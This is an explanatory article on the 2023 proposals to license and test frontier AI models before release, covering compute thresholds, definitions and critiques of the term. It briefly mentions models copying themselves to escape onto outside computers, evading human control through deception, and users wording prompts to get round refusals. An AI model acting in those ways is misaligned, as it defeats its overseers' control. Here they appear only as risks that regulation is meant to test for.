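# The 2023 proposals to regulate frontier AI: licensing, safety standards and risk assessment before release

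## What was proposed in 2023, and by whom?

In 2023 researchers, AI companies and United States senators proposed that governments regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models before their developers release them. Many existing and draft AI rules covered particular uses of AI, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. The new proposals focused on the model itself and would require its developer to tell a government about it, test it for dangerous abilities and, in some versions, hold a licence.

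Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues developed the idea most fully in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They define "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

### The technical terms

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 are the best-known kind. Developers usually start by training them to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. The trained model can answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. Because one model can be used in products across dozens of industries, a rule written for a single industry covers only part of what it does.

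Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several of the 2023 proposals rely on it because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. Compute is also expensive. The most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary of the paper they co-wrote with others under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions or more. On that estimate, the rules would apply to a handful of rich companies and not to most other developers.

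Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model.

A developer can release a model in several ways:

- It can keep the weights and let people use the model through a chatbot or an API (an application programming interface, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). OpenAI did this with GPT-4. According to Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the company did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models beyond itself and Microsoft.
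- It can give the weights to selected people. Meta did this in February 2023 with a language model called LLaMA, for which researchers had to apply. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms.
- It can put the weights online for anyone to download, with or without licence terms on their use. This is open release.

How a company releases a model matters to a regulator because the company can change or withdraw a model it runs behind an API, but cannot recall a model file that others have already copied.

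### The sequence of 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March and said it scored higher than ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*).

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that the point had come. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the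 letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The proposals that came next were for standing rules rather than a temporary pause.

On 16 May, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that their views differed widely. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them which two or three reforms they would make if the choice were theirs.

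Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, similar to the review the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts before approving medicines. He also asked for a monitoring agency with authority to recall products, and for funding for safety research.

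Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men on the main point. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and to rely on existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. She also agreed with Senator Chris Coons that the existing regulators were short of resources and legal powers. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing for clients, reported that some senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency.

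Altman's position was milder than the word "licence" suggests. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. His written testimony asked the government only to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", which could mean that companies report their models without needing permission. He later moved further from licensing. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach at another Senate hearing in May 2025. Altman there called requiring government approval before release "disastrous", according to thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

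"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a detailed proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, was published on 6 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments, including to test their systems internally and externally before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing common safety practices. Both schemes were voluntary, and neither gave a public authority the power to stop a release.

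In September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, brought licensing back to the Senate with a one-page outline for a law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* dates the announcement to 8 September, while the copy of the text held by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, is dated 7 September (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists licensing as the first of the framework's five pillars. The others are legal liability for harms,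 export restrictions, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Congress had not enacted the framework by September 2024, when AGORA collected its copy.

President Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that train very large models, including the results of their safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example in July. The order did not require developers to obtain a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding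 declaration on the risks of "frontier AI", a term that diplomats had quickly adopted from a policy paper.

### What the July paper contains

Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, policy institutes, a law firm and AI companies make their case in three parts. They begin with three problems that they think make frontier AI models harder to regulate than other software.

1. The unexpected capabilities problem: dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have sometimes jumped. Users also find abilities after release that the developer had missed.
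2. The deployment-safety problem: it is hard to prevent a model in use from causing harm, whether through misuse or through its own behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals.
3. The proliferation problem: a model's capabilities can spread quickly through open release, reproduction or theft.

The problems make each other worse. A developer cannot design safeguards for an ability it does not know about, and safeguards matter little if the ability is discovered only after the weights have spread. The paper therefore concludes that regulation has to begin during development and continue after release.

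The second layer of the proposal in "Frontier AI Regulation" consists of three "building blocks" for a government. The first is a process for writing and updating safety standards with industry, academics and civil society. The second is giving regulators visibility into who is building what, through disclosure, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance, for which the paper describes increasingly strict options: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can impose fines, and licences for releasing a model and possibly for developing one. The paper says that voluntary certification will probably not be enough by itself and that government intervention will be needed.

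Last come four initial safety standards, which state what a developer would actually have to do:

- assess the risks thoroughly, using tests of dangerous capabilities and of how controllable the model is;
- bring in outside experts to examine the model;
- follow a set protocol that ties the manner of release to the assessed risk, from release without restriction to no release at all;
- keep watching after release, and repeat the assessment when significant new information appears.

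"Frontier AI Regulation" describes licensing as warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. The paper says that the models then in use did not yet appear capable enough to meet its threshold of danger, and that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It takes no view on which agency should supervise, admits that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a statute, and notes that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager list as an open question whether a licensing regime would be "both warranted and feasible right now".

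The authors argue for acting in 2023 because the next generation of models might cross the threshold, nobody can reliably predict which model will, and setting up a regulator takes years while the technology moves faster. For now, they ask governments only to support work on standards and testing methods and to start collecting information. Their argument rests on a forecast, and they concede that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

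### How the proposals differed

The table compares the proposals. The three witnesses' positions come from the May hearing and, for Altman, also from his written testimony.

| Proposal | Registration or reporting | Licence | Testing before release | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI (May) | Possible alternative to a licence | Yes, above a capability threshold | Set tests plus independent audits | Yes |
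| Marcus (May) | Not among his three requests | Yes, on proof of safety | FDA-style review | Yes, with power of recall |
| Montgomery, IBM (May) | Disclosure of training data and performance | Potentially, for some tools | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Yes | An option, for the highest risks only | Risk assessment with outside scrutiny | Left open |
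| White House commitments (July) | No legal duty | No | Yes, but voluntary | No |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September) | Yes | Yes | Condition of the licence | Yes, an independent body |
| Executive Order 14110 (October) | Yes, above a compute threshold | No | Companies report their results | No, existing departments |

The proposals are closest on testing, though Montgomery's assessments concern uses of AI more than models. They differ most on which models the rules would cover, which the columns do not show. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, a product already on sale, as an example of a model whose developer should register, and they included models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Altman's licences were meant for future systems, as were those in the July paper, "Frontier AI Regulation". People who supported licensing advanced AI in the autumn of 2023 could therefore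 disagree about whether anyone needed a licence yet.

### The critics

Critics raised four objections. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw millions of radio licences there, makes three of them in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), although he wants standards and a new federal agency.

- Feasibility sceptics doubt that a licence can work when capable models are free to download; Wheeler expects "pirate AI" on the pattern of pirate radio.
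- Defenders of open release fear that the rules would end the free sharing of weights, on which outside researchers and smaller companies depend.
- Those who fear regulatory capture, the bending of regulation toward the interests of the firms it is meant to control, expect licences to shield the largest companies from competition.
- Those who put present harms first object that a regime for hypothetical future models draws attention away from the fraud and discrimination that people already commit with ordinary ones.

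## Which models count as frontier AI?

A law that requires frontier models to be registered, tested or licensed must define which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues define them as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but they consider this definition too loose for a statute. In an appendix, they examine tighter definitions, none of which fully satisfies them. Most of the laws that followed used the simplest option, a threshold for training compute.

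### The July definition, term by term

*Frontier AI Regulation* sets no numerical threshold for "highly capable". As a working guide, it focuses on foundation models that advance the state of the art, and it suggests identifying likely candidates by the very large amount of compute used to train them.

The term "foundation model" limits the category to models with broad abilities, which excludes narrow models, even lethal ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Anderljung and colleagues would not treat such a system as frontier AI, because a person who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it. They argue that existing laws should already cover that person, and they call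 for urgent changes wherever those laws do not. The developer of a foundation model may not intend harm or know that the model has a dangerous ability. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune (train further on a small, specialised set of data) to design poisons still counts as frontier AI, because the exclusion depends on the model's breadth, not the field in which it does harm.

"Sufficiently dangerous capabilities" are those that could lead to significant physical harm, or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. The authors give four examples:

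- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction from the user;
- unprecedented abilities in cyberattack that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

"Frontier AI Regulation" says it is not clear where to draw the line between frontier models and others. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include "highly persuasive" disinformation and "unprecedented" offensive cyber capabilities, but both terms are matters of degree, and the paper offers no measure for either.

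"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. The word "could" is needed because many of the proposed duties, risk assessment above all, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. If the definition covered only models that do have dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether it had a duty to test it. The definition therefore covers any model that there is good reason to think might have such capabilities, even though this will include some harmless ones.

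### Leaving danger out of the definition

Some of the 24 authors would have preferred a definition that does not mention danger. They would define frontier development as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, such as training models with more compute than any system already deployed. A regulator could apply that test without first judging how dangerous a model might be.

If frontier AI means only models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones, the definition misses later models that are just as dangerous. Suppose one company's model turns out to help amateurs make pathogens, and a year later a second company trains an equally capable model. The second model doesn't go beyond the first, so it falls outside the definition. A definition based on danger would cover both. Anderljung and colleagues expect that regulators who have identified some dangerous systems will also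 be able to recognise training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs are not the most advanced of their day.

Two months earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including Anderljung, had offered another definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They "loosely" define frontier models as those that come close to, or exceed, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design, or mix of capabilities and behaviours. Greater capability gives a model more ways to do harm, and novelty means that researchers understand it less well. They acknowledge in a footnote that determining "average capabilities" would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

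Shevlane and colleagues give danger as the reason for studying frontier models but leave it out of their definition of the frontier. They also describe the danger more specifically than Anderljung and colleagues do, saying that an "extreme" risk might mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A definition of frontier AI based on danger may cover no existing models, as Anderljung and colleagues thought was probably the case in July 2023, whereas one based on relative capability always covers some.

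Diplomats chose a relative definition. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition comes from the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where the wording differed only slightly from that of the Bletchley summit. Two of the people who wrote the paper had included danger in their 2023 definition. The relative definition suits a declaration because governments can sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but a company planning a model cannot tell from it whether the model will qualify.

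### What a statute would need

The appendix to the July paper starts with general requirements for legal definitions. A good definition covers neither too much nor too little, is precise, is understandable to non-experts, is easy to apply, and can accommodate technical change. For frontier AI, the appendix adds that a developer must be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply to a planned model, because they might cover training as well as release. The definition should therefore rest on things a developer decides in advance, such as data, algorithms and compute.

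Tests of a trained model can reveal dangerous capabilities, but "Frontier AI Regulation" reports no known rigorous way to predict them from a training plan. Each definition the paper considers uses something easier to observe instead.

**A regulator's list.** An expert body could list the dangerous capabilities and revise the list as technology and society's defences change. Testers would then know what to look for in a finished model, but a developer planning a training run still wouldn't know whether the model would have any of them. The paper also warns that the list could be too rigid for such a fast-moving field, or that regulators could keep lengthening it until it overburdened developers. A legislature could limit regulators' discretion by naming the factors they must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm a system would add. The paper predicts that such estimates would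 be exceedingly difficult and contentious.

Even "foundation model" would need a legal definition, because the term depends on how broad a model's training data is. A huge collection of web text is clearly broad and a set of weather records is clearly narrow, but many datasets fall somewhere in between. "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" suggests that a regulator might instead list types of model, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many topics.

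Regulators could define frontier AI by comparison with models already shown to be safe. If tests show that model A lacks dangerous capabilities, any model expected to perform worse than A is presumably safe too, and the rules need to cover only models likely to exceed it. Each such result would shrink the set of regulated models.

Predicting which of two models will be better is difficult. Model B may use less compute and data than model A and still outperform it because its algorithm is more efficient. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies guard closely. The method also assumes that tests can show that a model lacks an ability, which fits poorly with the paper's warning that developers miss abilities that users later discover.

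The rules could use a compute threshold, covering every foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP. A threshold is simple and objective, developers can apply it before training, and compute tracks capability at least roughly. It also indicates who can afford to comply, since "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" estimates that 10^26 FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more. The paper suggests exempting everything below the same threshold, so that small and academic developers would know for certain that the rules did not apply to them.

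Open release creates a gap in this scheme. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and puts the weights online. Someone else downloads them and trains the model for another 3 × 10^25. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither party used 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which here means from 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP upwards. That would narrow the gap, but it would also cover some of the developers the exemption was meant to exclude.

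### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of this efficiency gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The arithmetic is short. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it takes C / r^t. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for the same capability would be:

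| Years later | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the slowest rate, a developer could reach the original level after three years with 1/27 of the compute. At a sixfold rate, 1/216 would be enough. Under a fixed limit of 10^26, neither developer would have any regulatory obligations. The table assumes a constant rate and the same gain for every ability, so it shows the size of the problem but is not a forecast of any particular danger.

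Anderljung and colleagues propose lowering the threshold by a formula based on how new models perform on standardised benchmarks. They compare this to the way sums of money in American statutes rise with the consumer price index. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, but would still correspond to roughly the same level of capability.

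Such a formula can lower the threshold too slowly or too quickly. If the threshold fell threefold a year while efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could reach the original capability with an eighth of the permitted compute. Adjusting the threshold to match progress measured on benchmarks, instead of following a fixed schedule, should reduce that error. But the benchmarks would have to reflect the abilities that matter for safety, and general test scores may not.

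A falling threshold also covers more developers every year. At constant prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.7 million, compared with $100 million for a run at the original threshold, so crossing the threshold no longer shows that a company can easily pay for compliance. The paper also gives a reason to raise the threshold: society may build better defences against a given capability, so that models with it may no longer need special rules. The formula accounts only for efficiency, so someone would still have to decide what level of capability calls for special rules.

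US export controls show what can happen when a threshold doesn't adjust automatically. In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of "high-performance computers", initially defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms. Maas calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that lawmakers regulate a proxy for what worries them and the proxy stops matching the concern over time. He also warns that courts often read statutory terms in their ordinary meaning, so they might interpret "frontier AI" differently from what specialists intended if a law didn't define it.

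### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Schuett and colleagues note that this covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time.

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower, which is now in force. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California, in its law SB 53, and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

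If the estimates of efficiency gains are right, the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and the two states' matters less than it seems to. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 in about 25 months. If it grows sixfold each year, that will take about 15 months. Unless the thresholds are revised, the EU's lower one will cover a given capability for only a year or two longer than the states' will.

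The largest training runs have grown. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. He said leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

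If that figure is right, a model at 10^25 has about one per cent of the leaders' training compute and is hardly "frontier" in the relative sense. It may still be dangerous, because better algorithms may have given it abilities that would have needed far more compute in 2023. Lawmakers who use the relative definition from 2023 therefore have to raise the threshold over time to cover only the leaders, while those who use the other definition have to lower it to cover a fixed level of danger.

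### Compute as a first filter

Recent papers mostly treat training compute as useful for deciding which developers to examine, but inadequate for anything more. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot serve as a regulatory regime on their own. His main objection is that the executive order and the AI Act both count the compute used to train a model but ignore what happens when people run it (inference). A model can become more capable at that stage if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer.

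Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computing when it answers. His figures are hypothetical rather than measured. The extra computing also costs money, in some cases about as much as a small training run. Even so, a developer could use this method to stay well below a legal threshold without hiding anything. A developer could also stay below it by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or expanding a model that somebody has already trained.

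*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. It quotes Sara Hooker's harsher view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was one of the 24 authors of the July paper, who did not have to endorse every claim in it.

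Regulators could instead set the threshold by capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, but easier to evaluate. A rule might, for example, require a developer to add specified safeguards once its model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold reflects regulators' concerns much more closely than a count of operations does. But capabilities can be tested only after a model is trained, so the threshold is a poor way to decide who must notify a regulator before training.

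Regulators can use the two measures in sequence, with compute determining which developers must test their models and the test results determining what else those developers must do. Anderljung and colleagues used compute similarly in 2023, as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous. The weakness is that developers below the compute threshold don't have to test, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could have dangerous abilities that nobody was required to look for.

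Frontier AI still has no agreed definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens relatively benign models, and argues for one that changes with the technology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines frontier AI by capability and rejects fixed thresholds for compute or model size. Its definition is broader than that of 2023, because it includes agents and robots built on advanced models, as well as models at the frontier of specialised fields. The toxic-molecule designer might therefore count after all. Whether a system counts can also depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. These do affect what a system can do, but a developer could not apply such a definition before training.

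The white paper *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no single agreed definition of frontier AI. It groups the definitions in use by what they rely on: capability relative to other models, capability together with risk, training compute, or some mixture of capability and size. It also includes the view of critics who regard "frontier AI" as hype and would drop the term.

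## Why do critics object to the term frontier AI?

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself, so a better definition of frontier AI would not satisfy them. Helfrich (2024) argues in *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, that people should reject the term. Other critics complain that the category is vague, or that it flatters the companies whose models fall inside it. People often treat these complaints as one, but each needs its own evidence and remedy. For example, a new word would remove a misleading metaphor but leave the category vague.

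### How the term spread

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was taking part in the Bletchley summit, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. His remark prompted Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023), which traces the phrase through databases of news and academic articles. The earliest uses it reports date from 2018, and several come from Chinese news sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" here meant cutting-edge or pioneering, with no suggestion of danger.

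The term came to suggest danger in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues made danger part of its definition. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and OpenAI published the paper on its website when it came out. Stilgoe seems to have been wrong about who coined the phrase, but he had some reason to associate it with OpenAI.

Governments and companies took up the term within weeks. The White House used it in its document on the voluntary commitments of July 2023, according to *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks. In the same month, companies founded the Frontier Model Forum.

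The British government announced £100 million in April for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". By September it had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it defined "frontier AI" in almost the same words as the July summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager. In October it presented the summit as a chance to reach a global consensus on the risks of frontier AI. On the eve of the summit, The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023) called frontier AI "the latest buzzword".

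In Britain, "frontier AI" displaced "foundation model", which covers many models that nobody considers especially dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided the other obvious candidate, "general-purpose AI", so that readers would not confuse their category with the one in the EU AI Act and other legislation. They also wanted a narrower class, limited to general-purpose systems with relatively advanced and novel capabilities.

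That narrower class already had a plainer name, "highly capable foundation model", which Microsoft had used in a policy paper in May 2023. An expert quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* calls it a near-synonym for "frontier model". The guide adds that policymakers might find Microsoft's term easier to understand, since they already knew "foundation model" from the debate over the EU's law.

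The EU kept "general-purpose AI", so "frontier AI" only partly displaced other terms. Maas observes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

### Does the metaphor mislead?

Sanders and Schneier (2024) argue in their Jacobin essay, *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, that talk of a frontier gives powerful people an excuse to break rules. The essay begins with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 used westward expansion to explain American culture, government and self-reliance. From the 1980s onwards, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick described that expansion as a tool white settlers used to keep their advantage over other people. On this later view, "the frontier" was what Sanders and Schneier call a "permission structure", a polite excuse for taking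 what the settlers wanted.

In one essay, critics also argue that AI companies behave like frontier settlers. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land but could still stake private claims to the minerals and even exploit the water rights. AI companies train their models on often copyrighted data under an untested legal justification, and they had faced no significant penalty when the essay appeared. Developers of self-driving cars tried to skip permit processes. Other people bear much of the burden. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse. The critics argue that frontiers tempt people because they seem to offer growth for free.

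The introduction printed above the essay in Jacobin goes further, claiming that AI's "big-tech owners" have used the image of the frontiersman to declare themselves accountable to "no one and no law".

Sanders and Schneier give examples of companies stretching or ignoring rules, but they don't show that the frontier metaphor influenced those companies. They quote no AI company that appeals to the frontier to excuse its conduct, and the prospect of profit would explain every case they give. Uber and Airbnb, for example, had a financial reason to ignore local laws on taxis and hotels.

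Sanders and Schneier also differ from Helfrich in their target, which is the promotion of AI as humanity's next frontier. They use the phrase "modern frontier AI models" themselves, and their remedies include stronger market regulation, a public alternative to corporate AI and possibly a cap on profits, but no change of vocabulary. They fault the United States for leaving AI "a largely unregulated frontier". The July paper also uses "frontier" to argue for regulation, so it is a poor example of a permission structure.

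The metaphor can mislead in a more modest way, by suggesting discovery and innovation when the July definition concerns threats to public safety. John F. Kennedy called his programme the "New Frontier", and a recent bill to fund science was called the "Endless Frontier Act". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* reports that one person associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism, but that the word generally seems to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. Making Science Public compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A company that announces a "frontier model" sounds as though it has achieved something. "High-risk model" would fit the July definition at least as well, but few companies would use it in their publicity.

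### Does it favour hypothetical harms?

Stilgoe called the risks on the Bletchley agenda "mostly imaginary". He and others planned a fringe event for the day before the summit to discuss subjects such as policing, workers' rights, education and the climate impact of AI. An opinion article in Scientific American similarly argues that AI companies use another phrase, "existential risk", to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

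Some people who use the term "frontier AI" discuss present harms as well as future catastrophes. Schuett and colleagues write that frontier systems already pose significant risks, such as discriminatory text, deepfake pornography, political disinformation and personalised phishing messages. According to a UK government research paper, future frontier AI is expected to pose today's risks, such as fraud and biased decisions, with potentially greater impact and scale.

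Lazar (2024) uses the term in *Frontier AI Ethics*. He writes that some critics see nothing new in generative AI, while others focus on future systems that might threaten humanity's survival. He takes neither position and asks how AI agents are most likely to change society over the next five to ten years.

The word "frontier" can evidently cover present harms, but the July definition mostly leaves them out. A discriminatory hiring tool, however unjust, does not pose a severe risk to public safety in the sense the definition requires. "Frontier AI Regulation" says that the risks of current systems need urgent attention, but it leaves them to other rules. The British government accepted the same narrow focus when it adopted nearly the same definition for its taskforce. Stilgoe's complaint therefore applies more to the definition than to the label, because a "Highly Capable Foundation Model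 Taskforce" with that definition would have had the same focus.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers the charge that all work on future AI systems is speculation. It argues that people can think usefully about these systems if they are humble about what they know and consider only the possibilities they can understand reasonably well from present knowledge of AI and society. This argument supports careful forecasting, but it gives no reason to prefer forecasting to work on harms that have already occurred.

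### Is the category too vague?

Critics who call the category vague are right, at least for legal purposes, and Anderljung and colleagues concede this. The word "frontier" is also a problem because it ordinarily refers to the few most advanced models of the moment, whether or not they are dangerous. Two officials could agree to regulate "frontier AI" and have different lists of models in mind.

Other labels are also imprecise. "Advanced AI" leaves open how advanced a system must be. "General-purpose AI" covers both GPT-4 and a hypothetical system far more capable than it. One of the experts quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mostly dislikes "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, because it sounds specific but has no clear meaning. Replacing "frontier" with any of these terms would remove the colonial associations but would not make it clearer which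 systems are covered.

People who use the term reply that they need a name for the few most advanced models. The guide calls "frontier AI" very helpful for this, since much of the work on governing AI concerns those models. They do need one, because people have had the least time to study what the newest models can do, and few companies can afford to build them.

But the guide concedes that models behind the frontier could be dangerous, particularly as AI improves, and that a larger and more varied group of people will presumably have access to them. In its paper, the UK government similarly expects openly available models behind the frontier to improve and to pose "different regulatory challenges".

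This concession is a problem for anyone who uses the plain meaning of "frontier" to decide what to regulate. A dangerous model may do more harm after newer models overtake it than it could at the frontier, because many more people may have it by then. The July definition would still include that model, but the name describes it badly, and a legislator who relied on the name could easily leave it out.

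### Does it flatter the companies?

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example of how the term can serve as a compliment, because the four companies that founded it named it after their own lead over other developers. They defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers no existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced. It also leaves out danger, which was central to the July definition three weeks earlier.

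People have since begun to apply "frontier" to the companies that make the models, as in the title of *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, published in November 2025. Others can test whether a model is at the frontier, and a rival can displace it within months, but "frontier lab" sounds more like a permanent rank. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* warns that people who say "frontier AI" may seem more sympathetic to industry, because industry has settled on the term.

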